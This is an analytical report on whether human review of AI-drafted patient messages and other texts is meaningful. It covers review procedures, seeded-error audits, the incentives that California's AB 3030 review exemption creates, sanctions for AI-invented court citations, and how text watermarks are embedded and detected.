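The strongest evidence on the other side is a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Sánchez suggests that a marked spot on an X-ray is easy to check, whereas checking a fluent conclusion means redoing much of the reasoning. Nobody has tested that explanation. If it is right, an AI-drafted reply is among the harder things to review, because it is already a finished answer.

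### Why better drafts get less scrutiny

People check less carefully when a system is usually right. Biro and colleagues thought this might explain their results, since 14 of their 18 drafts contained no planted error. Errors also become rarer as drafts improve, and human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out. Proper checking can therefore take more effort as a system becomes more accurate.

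Some simple arithmetic shows what this does to the value of a review. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models the share of final outputs that are wrong as the AI's error rate multiplied by the chance that the reviewer misses an error. Suppose that 7% of drafts are unsafe and reviewers miss 70% of the errors:

0.07 × 0.70 = 0.049

If 7% of drafts are unsafe and doctors miss 70% of those, about 5 in every 100 messages would go out unsafe, and review would stop about 2. The example is only illustrative, because the 7% comes from ratings of cancer replies in Boston and the 70% roughly from planted errors in primary care. It also assumes that doctors use every draft and add no mistakes of their own.

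Now suppose that better software cuts the share of unsafe drafts to 1%, and that reviewers relax and miss 90% of them. Only 9 messages in 1,000 would go out unsafe, so patients would be better off despite the weaker checking. But review would catch an unsafe draft in only 1 message in 1,000. "A doctor reviewed this" would be true of every message, even though the review would rarely have made a difference.

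### How long doctors spend on drafts

Checking a draft carefully should take time, and doctors at the Dutch university hospital appear to have spent some time on it. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found that doctors spent a median of 53 seconds between opening a message and starting a reply when they went on to use a substantial part of the draft, compared with 34 seconds when they chose a blank reply. Writing then took 74 seconds with the draft and 88 without, and the total time was almost the same, at 153 and 157 seconds.

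The 19 extra seconds before starting are about enough to read a 50-word draft once, with a few seconds left over. Doctors may also have checked facts while they edited, but we can't tell from the logs. They kept almost none of the draft's wording in more than half of the replies that began from one, which is some evidence that they felt free to reject it.

American results are similar. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* followed 122 physicians in San Diego and found that access to drafts increased reading time, left reply time unchanged and made replies longer. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports median response times of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, though the time staff spent reviewing or ignoring other drafts often cancelled out the gain. In a pilot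 cited in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, drafts saved support staff 23 seconds per reply and clinicians 3 seconds.

These results will disappoint a hospital that bought the software to save time. They are mildly reassuring for patients, since a large drop in time per message would be hard to reconcile with careful review. But similar times don't prove that clinicians checked the drafts. In another pilot covered by the same review, clinicians felt less burdened even though their reading and writing times hadn't changed. They may have been glad not to have to find the words, or they may have been thinking less about the answer.

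### A review procedure for message A

A clinic could ask its doctors to work through these steps:

1. Read the patient's message, and look at the record if the question is clinical.
2. Before seeing the draft, write one line on what the reply should say.
3. Compare the draft with that line, and use the record to settle any disagreement.
4. Check every name, dose, date and test result in the draft.
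5. Look for a missing question, warning or sign of urgency.
6. Correct the draft or discard it, then send the reply.

Step 2 is the least familiar. Sánchez recommends forming a view before consulting an AI, but presents this as a proposal that nobody has properly tested. There are reasons to expect it to help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's answers to questions it was unsure about adopted the wrong ones more often than not. People also don't reliably look at the evidence first. Four of the eight clinicians surveyed in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* said they used the AI's summary before reviewing the record.

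The Dutch hospital's software showed the patient's message and the draft together, which makes it hard for a doctor to think of her own answer. A clinic could hide the draft until the doctor has typed her own one-line answer. For message A, that might be "could be the new tablets, ask about dizziness, call today if she faints". This would be a nuisance for a request to move an appointment, so it makes sense to reserve it for clinical questions.

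Software can help with step 4 by highlighting the claims that need checking and linking each one to the record. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a protocol for a study of AI-written discharge documents, has a useful checklist for reviewers. It covers factual errors, omissions, statements that the source documents don't support, unclear wording and contradictions.

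Highlighting has its own risks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the AI's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. The automated checker in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* often flagged clear messages as ambiguous, and doctors will learn to ignore such warnings. The mammography results suggest that reviewers will also read less carefully wherever there is no flag. It seems safer to highlight every checkable claim than only those the software flags as suspicious.

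Short drafts are easier to check. At the Dutch hospital, replies based on the shortest drafts took a median of 117 seconds in total, compared with 198 for those based on the longest, although harder questions probably got longer drafts. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the Dartmouth study, says in Dartmouth's account that a doctor who has to change 75% of a message may do better to write it from scratch. The cuts should come from pleasantries and general education, because a draft that gets down to 50 words by dropping the advice about fainting is worse even though it is quicker to read.

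Clinics should also limit how many drafts they ask doctors to read. The New York researchers, whose system drafted an answer to every message, now suggest drafting only where a draft is likely to help. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite estimates that clinicians spend 50 minutes a day on up to 20 messages, or two and a half minutes each. If managers double the number of messages because of the new software, doctors will skip steps 2 to 5 first.

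A sample draft reproduced in the San Diego study ended by stating that a named person had "reviewed and edited" the message, but the software had written that sentence before anyone reviewed the draft. If a clinic wants to tell patients about the review, it should add the statement after step 6.

The same procedure works for message C, the flood notice, if the engineer writes down the river level and the closed roads before reading the chatbot's draft.

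### Measuring whether review works

An organisation can easily measure how often its staff edit drafts and how long they spend reading them. Measuring how many errors they catch is harder, because somebody has to know where the errors are.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Editing rate | How often, or how much, reviewers change drafts | Reviewers restyle sound drafts and can edit a faulty one without fixing it |
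| Reading time | Seconds between opening a message and acting on it | An open screen doesn't prove attention, and a doctor who knows the patient may need little time |
| Catch rate | The share of known errors that reviewers correct | The result depends on which errors the tester chose, and small tests are imprecise |

Editing rate counts corrections and stylistic changes alike, though it is the most tempting of the three because the records system logs it automatically. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that many edits to AI-written notes only rearranged or condensed them, while others corrected details such as doses. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, a manager looking at editing rates would have given credit to doctors who improved the wording of a dangerous reply but left it dangerous.

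Reading time can reveal the worst reviews, since nobody can review a 160-word clinical reply in two seconds. A longer time is only weak evidence that the reviewer was careful. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents described long exchanges in which they had paid no real attention, and some hadn't noticed their lapses at the time. The researchers found no single behaviour that consistently marked good or bad oversight.

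A seeded-error test measures the catch rate directly. The clinic plants known errors in some drafts, lets doctors handle them as usual, and counts how many errors they correct. The software must hold back every seeded reply so that no patient receives one. The errors should resemble those the drafting system makes, including omissions and misjudged urgency as well as wrong doses. Doctors should know that the clinic runs such tests, but not which drafts are seeded. The clinic should also count the sound drafts that doctors make worse, because a doctor who rewrote everything would catch most of the errors but gain nothing from the software.

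Suppose that the doctors in a clinic correct 6 of 20 seeded errors. Their catch rate is 30%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 12% to 54%. If they caught 10 of 20 after a training session, the new interval would run from about 27% to 73%, and the clinic couldn't be confident that the training had helped. With 100 seeded errors, the interval for a 30% catch rate would narrow to about 21% to 40%.

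Those intervals treat each error as a separate trial. If 20 doctors review the same faulty draft, all 20 results concern one error, which may be unusually hard to catch. A clinic learns more by testing 20 different errors. It should also give some doctors the same patient messages without drafts, a comparison that Biro and colleagues didn't have.

The hardest choice is how often to plant errors. If 1 real draft in 100 is unsafe, a realistic test needs 2,000 drafts to include 20 errors, and most clinics will want an answer sooner. Planting errors more often gives a faster result but keeps doctors more alert than they would normally be. More than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation by Biro and colleagues contained a planted error, so doctors whose software is usually right may catch an even smaller share of errors than the doctors in that simulation did.

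## Judging whether review exemptions reward token review

Doctors missed about two thirds of the planted errors in the simulation, so a busy doctor may wonder whether careful reading is worth the time. She violates California's AB 3030 if she sends an unread draft about a patient's health without an AI notice, but the patient receives the same message as if she had spent two minutes checking it.

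The argument that exemptions encourage token review runs as follows:

1. Labelling a message as AI-drafted costs the sender some trust.
2. Real review costs the sender time.
3. Token review costs the sender almost nothing.
4. Outsiders can't tell a real review from a token one.
5. Regulators and courts rarely punish token review.
6. Senders usually take the cheapest course open to them.
7. Therefore, a rule that waives the label after review leads many senders to token review.

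Premise 6 is unfair to many doctors, who read drafts because they care what happens to the patient. Doctors at the Dutch hospital took longer to start a reply when they used a draft, which suggests they did more than click "send". But an exemption also covers tired and careless doctors, and the argument requires only that there be many of them.

Lawyers noticed the risk soon after California passed the law. In *California Passes Law Regulating Generative AI Use in Healthcare*, Metnick, Spinelli and Watson (2024) advised health organisations to strengthen their procedures so that review doesn't become "a rubber stamp of approval". They also noted concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security. Exempt messages needn't mention AI or review, so patients would feel secure because they assumed the doctor wrote the message.

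### Lessons from rules on government algorithms

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) identified a similar weakness in rules on software that helps officials make decisions, such as programs that score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. Read literally, such a restriction does not apply if a human takes any part in the decision. Green argues that this may give agencies an incentive to add a superficial human step.

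Seven of the policies required "meaningful" human input instead, but none defined it precisely. The European Commission's guidelines on published text are more precise because they list what doesn't count as review. AB 3030 doesn't define "read and reviewed", so it is closer to the policies that Green criticises.

Green's other main objection is that oversight rules move blame from the people who choose a system to those who operate it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the software vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. But the police leadership had chosen to use the system, which the chief himself said was wrong 96% of the time. Similarly, a clinic's managers choose the drafting software and decide how many messages each doctor must answer, but the doctor is the one who supposedly reviewed the reply.

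Green didn't measure how often officials rubber-stamped decisions before and after a rule took effect, so the survey shows that the incentive exists but not how strong it is. Some of his evidence points away from rubber-stamping, since American judges regularly overrode the risk scores, though this usually made their decisions worse. A doctor can also check a dose against the record more easily than a judge can check a risk score.

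### The sender's choice as a small model

Suppose that software has drafted a reply and a rule like California's applies. The sender has three choices:

| Choice | Cost to the sender |
|---|---|
| Label the draft and send it without review | L |
| Review it properly and send it without a label | r |
| Give it token review and send it without a label | t + qF + E |

L is the sender's loss from labelling the message, mainly lost trust. The sender loses r to the time a real review takes, and t to the few seconds a token review takes. The chance that somebody detects a particular token review and a regulator punishes it is q, and the sender's loss from the punishment is F. E is the sender's average loss per message from errors that a real review would have caught.

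Token review is the cheapest choice if it costs less than both alternatives:

t + qF + E < r

t + qF + E < L

The expected penalty, qF, has to be smaller than both what the sender saves by skipping the review and what the sender saves by leaving off the label, after allowing for t and E.

Stronger enforcement doesn't always produce more review. If adding a label takes less work than a real review, a sender who fears punishment will add the label and still not read the draft. The patient at least learns that AI was involved.

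### A worked example

For illustration, suppose a real review takes 90 seconds, a token review takes 5, and a doctor's time costs $2 a minute. Token review then saves 85 seconds, worth $2.83. Wrigley (2024) reports in *California AB 3030* that violations carry civil penalties of up to $25,000 each under the state's existing rules for licensed facilities.

If errors cost the sender nothing and a label would cost more than a review, the penalty deters token review only when

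q > 2.83 / 25,000, or about 1 in 8,800.

A doctor who answers 20 messages a day for 220 days a year sends 4,400, so she would have to expect a $25,000 penalty about once every two years. The Medical Board of California, which handles complaints about physicians, forecast that its costs of enforcing AB 3030 would be "likely minor". The forecast doesn't show how many penalties the board has imposed, but the board was evidently not planning for cases on that scale.

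The table shows the expected penalty per message for different values of F and q. Token review pays whenever the figure is below $2.83.

| Penalty (F) | q = 1 in 1,000 | q = 1 in 10,000 | q = 1 in 100,000 | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $0.03 | about 1 in 880 |
| $25,000 | $25.00 | $2.50 | $0.25 | about 1 in 8,800 |
| $250,000 | $250.00 | $25.00 | $2.50 | about 1 in 88,000 |

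A regulator can make up for poor detection with a very large penalty only if senders expect it to be imposed. The EU's maximum of €15 million would then deter token review even if the authorities caught only one case in several million, but senders know that no authority is likely to impose it for one unread flood notice.

Detection is especially unlikely when it depends on complaints from patients who don't know about the AI. Suppose that 1 unread draft in 100 contains a serious error, that somebody reports 1 in 50 of those errors, and that the regulator can prove in half of the reported cases that nobody read the draft:

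1/100 × 1/50 × 1/2 = 1/10,000

The expected penalty is then $2.50, slightly less than the time is worth. If better software cuts serious errors to 1 draft in 1,000, the expected penalty falls to 25 cents. Better drafts therefore make token review safer for the sender as well as for the patient.

The calculation treats each message separately, which could understate the deterrent. If one complaint leads an investigator to a log of 500 messages sent without being read, the clinic may face a penalty for each of them. The calculation also assumes that the person who saves the time pays the fine. In practice the doctor saves the time and the facility pays, so the doctor has more to fear from her licensing board than from the fine.

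### What errors cost the sender

Even without disclosure rules, doctors have reasons to check drafts, because a patient who comes to harm may sue or leave. Suppose that 1 draft in 100 contains a serious error, and that 1 in 100 of those errors costs the sender $50,000. Serious errors would then cost the sender an average of $5 per message.

Only errors that a real review would have caught count towards E. If careful doctors catch 30% of errors, E is $1.50, less than the $2.83 they would save by not looking. If they catch 70%, E is $3.50, and real review is worth the time even with no regulator. A clinic that makes review more effective, for example by having doctors write their own answer before they see the draft, also gives them a stronger reason to review. Malpractice insurance weakens this incentive, since an insurer may pay most of the claim.

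Premise 3 is therefore not always true. Token review takes almost no time, but it can harm a sender who bears the consequences of mistakes.

### What a label costs a clinic

Several health systems chose not to tell patients about AI drafts before any exemption encouraged this. In 2024, about 15,000 doctors and assistants at more than 150 health systems were using the drafting tool in MyChart, Epic's patient portal, according to a New York Times report that Pinder (2024) quotes. Officials at several of those systems acknowledged that they didn't disclose the AI-generated content. This fits the premise that labels have drawbacks, although some systems may simply have seen no benefit in them. The lack of disclosure isn't evidence that doctors left the drafts unread.

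UC San Diego Health made the opposite choice. Its notice reads "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?* reports that the system's AI governance committee debated whether the notice was necessary, since clinicians already use other documentation shortcuts and a mention of AI might worry patients. Its leaders chose to include it partly because AI-assisted replies might stand out from a clinician's usual style, and they evidently thought a patient's suspicion could do more damage than the notice.

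For message A, the clinic's reply about a medicine, L may well be small. In the Duke survey, an AI label left three fewer people in every hundred satisfied. If a clinic would rather accept that loss than spend a doctor's time on review, it can label its drafts honestly and has little reason to pretend that anyone reviewed them. The temptation to pretend is greatest where a label would hurt most, as with message B, the manager's condolence email, but no disclosure rule covers that message.

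### Court filings with invented citations

Court filings can show whether personal liability makes people check what they sign. A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for it, even if an AI system wrote every word. Invented citations are also easier to catch than bad medical advice, because the other side often has a lawyer with a strong reason to look up each case.

In 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, was widely publicized, but other lawyers later made the same mistake. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions dealing with AI-invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software company, counted the US entries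 involving lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October.

However, the numbers are no longer rising. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The recent figures may still grow as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database gained 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, at least 33 of which must be from before October. But the third quarter would need another 60 cases to overtake the second.

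Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI tools, and thinks the number of cases is fairly small. If he is right about the cause, the fall doesn't show that lawyers are checking more carefully. Fewer unread briefs now contain an invented case for an opponent to find, so a lawyer who doesn't check is less likely to get into trouble. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, notes that the problem is now often false quotations from real cases.

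Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). These litigants have no licence to lose, and New York state judges aren't imposing big fines on them (*NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). Lawyers make up a large minority. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) gives a count of US cases from 2026 up to late July, which attributes 405 of 668 to self-represented people, 256 to lawyers and 4 to judges.

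Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 US cases from 2025, or 19%, but in 58 of the 668 cases from 2026, or 9%. The balance between lawyers and self-represented people hardly changed, so it doesn't explain the drop. Courts may not have finished with some of the newer cases and could still impose sanctions in them. Sanctions of $1,000 to $5,000 were the most common in both years.

Lawyers fare worse than the overall figures suggest, and punishment isn't especially rare once a court has found invented material in a lawyer's brief. Vaquill AI found a sum of money in 158 of 587 US entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. Some were awards of the other side's legal fees rather than fines. The data also include a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries.

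None of this gives q, the chance that a lawyer who files an unread brief is sanctioned. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't track all fake citations, and nobody knows how many unread briefs passed without comment. For example, if checking a brief takes two hours at $300 an hour, a lawyer saves $600 by not doing it, so a $3,000 sanction deters only if q is above 1 in 5. If damage to the lawyer's reputation brings the total cost to $60,000, q only needs to be above 1 in 100.

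Being removed from a case can also hurt a lawyer more than the fine. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California lawyer who relied on fictitious citations in three filings. A federal judge barred the lawyer from representing the clients in that dispute and ordered payment of up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs.

In *Fletcher*, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief that only she had signed. The court listed 16 fabricated quotations and 5 other serious misstatements. It concluded that she had used AI for much or all of the brief, hadn't verified the result and wasn't forthcoming when the judges asked about it.

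That court had earlier considered requiring filers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy. It dropped the idea after receiving 13 comments, many pointing out that existing rules already require accurate filings. On the model's terms this was reasonable, because a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it could do the same with a certificate. A certificate is more useful if others can check it. One state's new rule, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", which an opponent can look up.

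These cases can't prove that exemptions cause token review, because the lawyers weren't reviewing drafts to avoid a label. Some may have trusted the software out of ignorance, particularly in 2023. But if a signature and the threat of sanctions don't reliably make lawyers check citations that an opponent can look up, a doctor's name is weak evidence that she checked a message whose errors the patient probably can't recognise.

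### The case for exemptions

Metnick and colleagues report that state medical associations supported California's exemption because they feared that required labelling would discourage providers from using AI to save time. That concern gives no reason to expect the exemption to lead to more review.

A better defence is that an exemption rewards people for reviewing. If every AI-drafted message needs the same label, a doctor who checks her drafts suffers the same loss of trust as one who doesn't. An exemption lets her avoid that loss by reviewing them.

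The model shows when this works. Under a universal label, the sender bears the cost of the label either way, so real review is worthwhile only if

r < t + E.

Under an exemption, a sender who wants to avoid the label prefers real review to token review if

r < t + E + qF.

An exemption differs from a universal label only in the expected penalty for token review. If nobody ever detects token review, the exemption gives senders no more reason to review properly than the label does, and recipients lose the notice as well. If detection is good enough, the exemption produces extra review. Suppose real review costs $2.83 more than token review and E is $1.50. A doctor under a universal label wouldn't review. With an exemption and an expected penalty of $2.50, token review would cost her $4.00 more in errors and penalties, so she would do the real review.

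Defenders can also argue that patients would soon ignore a label that appeared on every message. A notice that appears only when no clinician has checked the text is more useful, because it tells patients which messages to read with care. This is a good argument as long as patients can trust that a clinician has reviewed any message without a notice. If many doctors skip the review and still leave off the notice, patients will trust messages that nobody has read.

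None of the evidence cited here compares how carefully doctors reviewed drafts before and after AB 3030 took effect, so it is unknown how much the law's exemption has encouraged token review in California. The argument against exemptions is strongest where regulators rely on complaints and senders face few consequences for errors, and weak where a clinic checks its own reviewers or would face serious consequences for a mistake.

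### Comparing the remedies

Each of the following remedies changes a different part of the sender's calculation:

| Remedy | Effect in the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose drafting and review together | Token review no longer avoids the cost of a label | Careful reviewers bear that cost too |
| Random audits | Raises q without waiting for a complaint | Auditors may mistake quick, competent review for token review |
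| Seeded-error thresholds | Makes the exemption depend on catching errors | Small clinics can't test enough drafts for a reliable result |
| Retained logs | Raises the chance of proving token review | Nobody may look at them |
| A named reviewer | Puts more of F and E on one person | That person may not control the workload |

When a message must disclose both AI drafting and human review, as the April 2024 version of AB 3030 would have required, a doctor who hasn't read the draft gains little by claiming that she has. The German experiments on medical advice found that people trusted a combined label no more than a plain AI label. But a careful doctor also gets little credit for her review, so requiring both disclosures reduces dishonesty more than it increases review.

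The wording also has to be true, and the automatic "reviewed and edited" line in the San Diego sample wasn't guaranteed to be. A Colorado health system has the opposite weakness, because doctors can delete the disclosure from its messages (Fast Company Middle East). One patient there, Tom Detner, said a message had sounded exactly like his doctor and that he was glad of the disclosure. Patients who know about the AI are also more likely to question an odd sentence, which raises q.

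Random audits probably offer the most deterrence for the money. Suppose a clinic audits 1 message in 200 and an auditor recognises half of the token reviews. Then q is 1 in 400, and a penalty of about $1,130 is enough to outweigh the $2.83 saved. If each audit takes 10 minutes at $2 a minute, auditing costs 10 cents per message. Losing access to the drafting tool for a month might be unpleasant enough to replace a fine.

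The auditor should compare the reply with the patient's record rather than rely on reading times. Counting unedited drafts would be worse than using reading times, because doctors who had to prove their diligence by editing would soon change sound drafts. Green describes official guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if humans agree with the software too often, and warns that people's overrides often make decisions worse.

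Audits measure whether doctors review drafts. To measure whether the review works, a regulator could use seeded-error tests and let a clinic omit labels only while its doctors catch a set share of the planted errors. A sincere doctor who misses dangerous mistakes would then rightly count against the clinic, because her patients aren't getting the protection that justifies the exemption.

The threshold would have to allow for chance. If a clinic had to catch 14 of 20 independent planted errors to pass, one that normally catches 80% would still fail about 9% of the time, and one that normally catches half would pass about 6% of the time. A large hospital can reduce both risks by planting more errors. Small practices would need to pool their results, which would let a careless practice pass because others in the pool were careful.

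Keeping logs does little by itself, but it makes complaints and audits more effective. In the earlier example, a regulator could prove half of the reported cases. If it could prove only 1 in 20 without logs, q would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The log should record who opened the draft, whether they opened the patient's record, what they changed and when they sent it. Bontcheva and colleagues make such records optional under the EU's code. But logs also let managers watch their staff closely.

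Naming the reviewer is useful when someone other than the named sender did the checking. If a nurse reviewed message A, the patient would learn from her name who had considered the question. Naming the doctor as reviewer would add little pressure to check carefully, because her name is already at the bottom. The court cases suggest that holding a named person liable isn't enough to ensure careful review, and Green's criticism applies fully if the clinic gives that person 100 drafts and an hour to read them.

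Green would put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, a government agency would have to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get approval after public review. Requiring all this of every clinic with a drafting tool would be excessive. A lighter version would require a clinic to publish the rate at which its doctors catch errors in drafts, and the number of drafts and hours behind that rate, before it could leave the label off.

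## Reading a watermark in a short, edited message

A patient who suspects that software drafted her doctor's reply can't see the clinic's logs, and few readers can recognise AI text by its style. Several AI providers now watermark the text their models write, and Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks even on text that a human has reviewed. A detector can test for a watermark, but the patient has no access to the detector, many replies are too short to test reliably, and editing weakens the mark.

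### How a key settles the choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible next token is, then picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey" without much change in meaning, and ordinarily a random number determines which one the model picks.

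A watermark changes where that random number comes from:

1. The provider keeps a secret key.
2. Before each word, the software combines the key with the few words that came before and calculates a number that looks random.
3. That number settles which of the plausible words the model writes.
4. Later, a detector with the same key goes through the text, recalculates the numbers and counts how often the words agree with them.
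5. The detector works out how likely so much agreement would be in text written without the key.

Readers don't notice the watermark because the model still picks words it might have picked anyway. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a technical post by the French AI company Mistral, compares this to coin tosses generated from a secret number. The tosses look ordinary, but anyone who knows the number can reproduce them. An ordinary coin would match a given run of 12 tosses only about once in 4,100 attempts.

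The method only works where more than one word would fit. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which only "Mathematica" is right. The names of the medicine in message A (the clinic's reply) and the closed roads in message C (the flood notice) leave equally little choice, so most of the watermark is in the friendly sentences around them.

### Which providers watermark text

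*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Nature, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method. The model draws several candidates for the next word and compares them in a knockout tournament. In each round, every candidate gets a score based on the key and the preceding words. The candidate with the higher score advances, ties are broken at random, and the model writes the final winner. When the detector recalculates the scores for a finished text, they average slightly higher than in unmarked text because the model wrote only the winners.

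According to Anthropic, Google also served watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini chatbot to check whether they noticed, and found no statistically significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. The watermark applies worldwide because the company doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. By December it covered many old and new Claude models, including those available to businesses through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Some older models may not carry the watermark reliably under certain settings. An American clinic whose drafting software runs on Claude could therefore be sending watermarked replies without knowing it.

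OpenAI followed on 5 October 2026 with a watermark called textGrain, but applied it more narrowly. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex would mark text by default only for eligible users in the EU. Businesses anywhere that build on OpenAI's models can switch the watermark on for some of those models, but it is off by default. If the manager in message B used ChatGPT in Chicago, the condolence email probably has no watermark, but it does have one if the manager used a current Claude model.

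Li Xiang, who is first author on OpenAI's technical report, explained the idea behind the watermark in an interview for 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper. Suppose a model would normally call the weather "warm" or "cold" equally often. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The two words stay equally likely across all the keys, but someone who holds a particular key can test for the bias it introduces.

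Gemini uses SynthID-Text too, according to 樊. Mistral published its own watermark and detector on 2 December 2026. Anthropic says around 190 organisations have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which includes commitments on marking.

### A worked example with two lists

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a simpler scheme, described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023). Before each word, the scheme uses the key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into two lists, then makes the model more likely to choose words from one of them. Mistral notes that this biases what the model writes, which newer methods avoid.

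Suppose the two lists are the same size. A person writing without the key will pick words from the favoured list about half the time, by luck. If g of the T words in a message come from the favoured list, the detector calculates

z = (g − T/2) / (0.5 × √T)

Chance alone would give about T/2 matches. The denominator, 0.5 × √T, is how far the count typically falls from T/2 by chance. For comparison, 100 coin tosses usually give between 45 and 55 heads, which is within 5 of the expected 50. A z of 2 means that the number of matches exceeds T/2 by twice the typical difference.

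Suppose that 60% of the words in a watermarked text match, and that editing cuts this to 55%:

| Message | Matching words, on average | z | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 words, unedited | 33 | 1.5 | about 1 in 14 |
| 150 words, unedited | 90 | 2.4 | about 1 in 140 |
| 600 words, unedited | 360 | 4.9 | about 1 in 2 million |
| 150 words, edited | 82.5 | 1.2 | about 1 in 9 |
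| 600 words, edited | 330 | 2.4 | about 1 in 140 |

Rewording weakens a watermark because the new words match the key only by chance. Editing that halves the surplus of matches also halves z. Since making a text four times as long only doubles z, the edited message must be four times as long to provide the same evidence.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a cut-off of z above 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed. A message needs about 400 words to reach it at 60% agreement and about 1,600 at 55%, and few emails are that long.

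A laxer cut-off catches more watermarked messages but also leads to more false accusations. If the detector flags roughly 1% of unmarked texts, it will catch slightly more than half of the unedited 150-word messages in this example and about 1 in 8 of the edited ones. It can't catch them all because the share of matches varies between messages, and 60% is the average.

The watermarks now in use outperform this simple one. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector, with a target of 1% false positives, found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics. At roughly three English words to four tokens, the psychology passages had about 150 and 300 words. Mistral reports finding 91% to 95% of its marked 256-token texts with a target of only 0.1% false positives. Both companies tested their own systems on unedited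 model output, and OpenAI cautions that such results do "not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use".

Short messages are easier to test in bulk. Twenty clinic replies of 55 words each make 1,100 words, and at 60% agreement the batch would give a z of about 6.6. A hospital or regulator with access to the detector could therefore establish that a clinic was using AI drafts even if no single reply gave a clear result, but it wouldn't know which replies were drafted by AI.

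### How many human writers a test would accuse

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low until somebody tests a lot of messages. Suppose an employer tests 10,000 emails of about 150 words. Staff wrote 9,000 of them unaided and used a watermarked AI tool for the other 1,000. The detector catches 80% of the AI drafts and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones:

1,000 × 0.80 = 800 correct flags

9,000 × 0.01 = 90 false accusations

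About 1 flag in 10 is then wrong. The proportion gets much worse if fewer people use AI, or if they edit their drafts and the detector catches only 20%:

| AI drafts among 10,000 emails | Share of AI drafts caught | Correct flags | False accusations | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 90 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 90 | 31% |
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 99 | 55% |
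| 100 | 20% | 20 | 99 | 83% |

In the last row, an employer who disciplined everyone the detector flagged would be wrong five times out of six. This is because there are far more human-written emails than in the first row, not because the detector wrongly flags a larger share of them.

False positives also add up for individuals. A doctor who sends 4,400 messages a year and never uses AI would have about 44 flagged if they were all long enough to test. An employer who sees 44 positive results in her file may doubt her denials.

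With a stricter cut-off of z above 4, the two-list detector would be expected to flag fewer than one of the 9,000 human emails, but it would catch only about 60 of the 1,000 unedited AI drafts. Better detectors ease this trade-off. At the rates Mistral reports, the employer with 1,000 AI drafts would make about 9 false accusations and more than 900 correct ones, as long as staff did not edit the drafts.

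These calculations assume that messages are independent, but real messages often share text. With a fixed key, a given phrase always scores the same. If a clinic's standard paragraph on when to seek urgent care happens to match the key unusually well, it will raise the score of every reply that contains it, including those a doctor typed herself.

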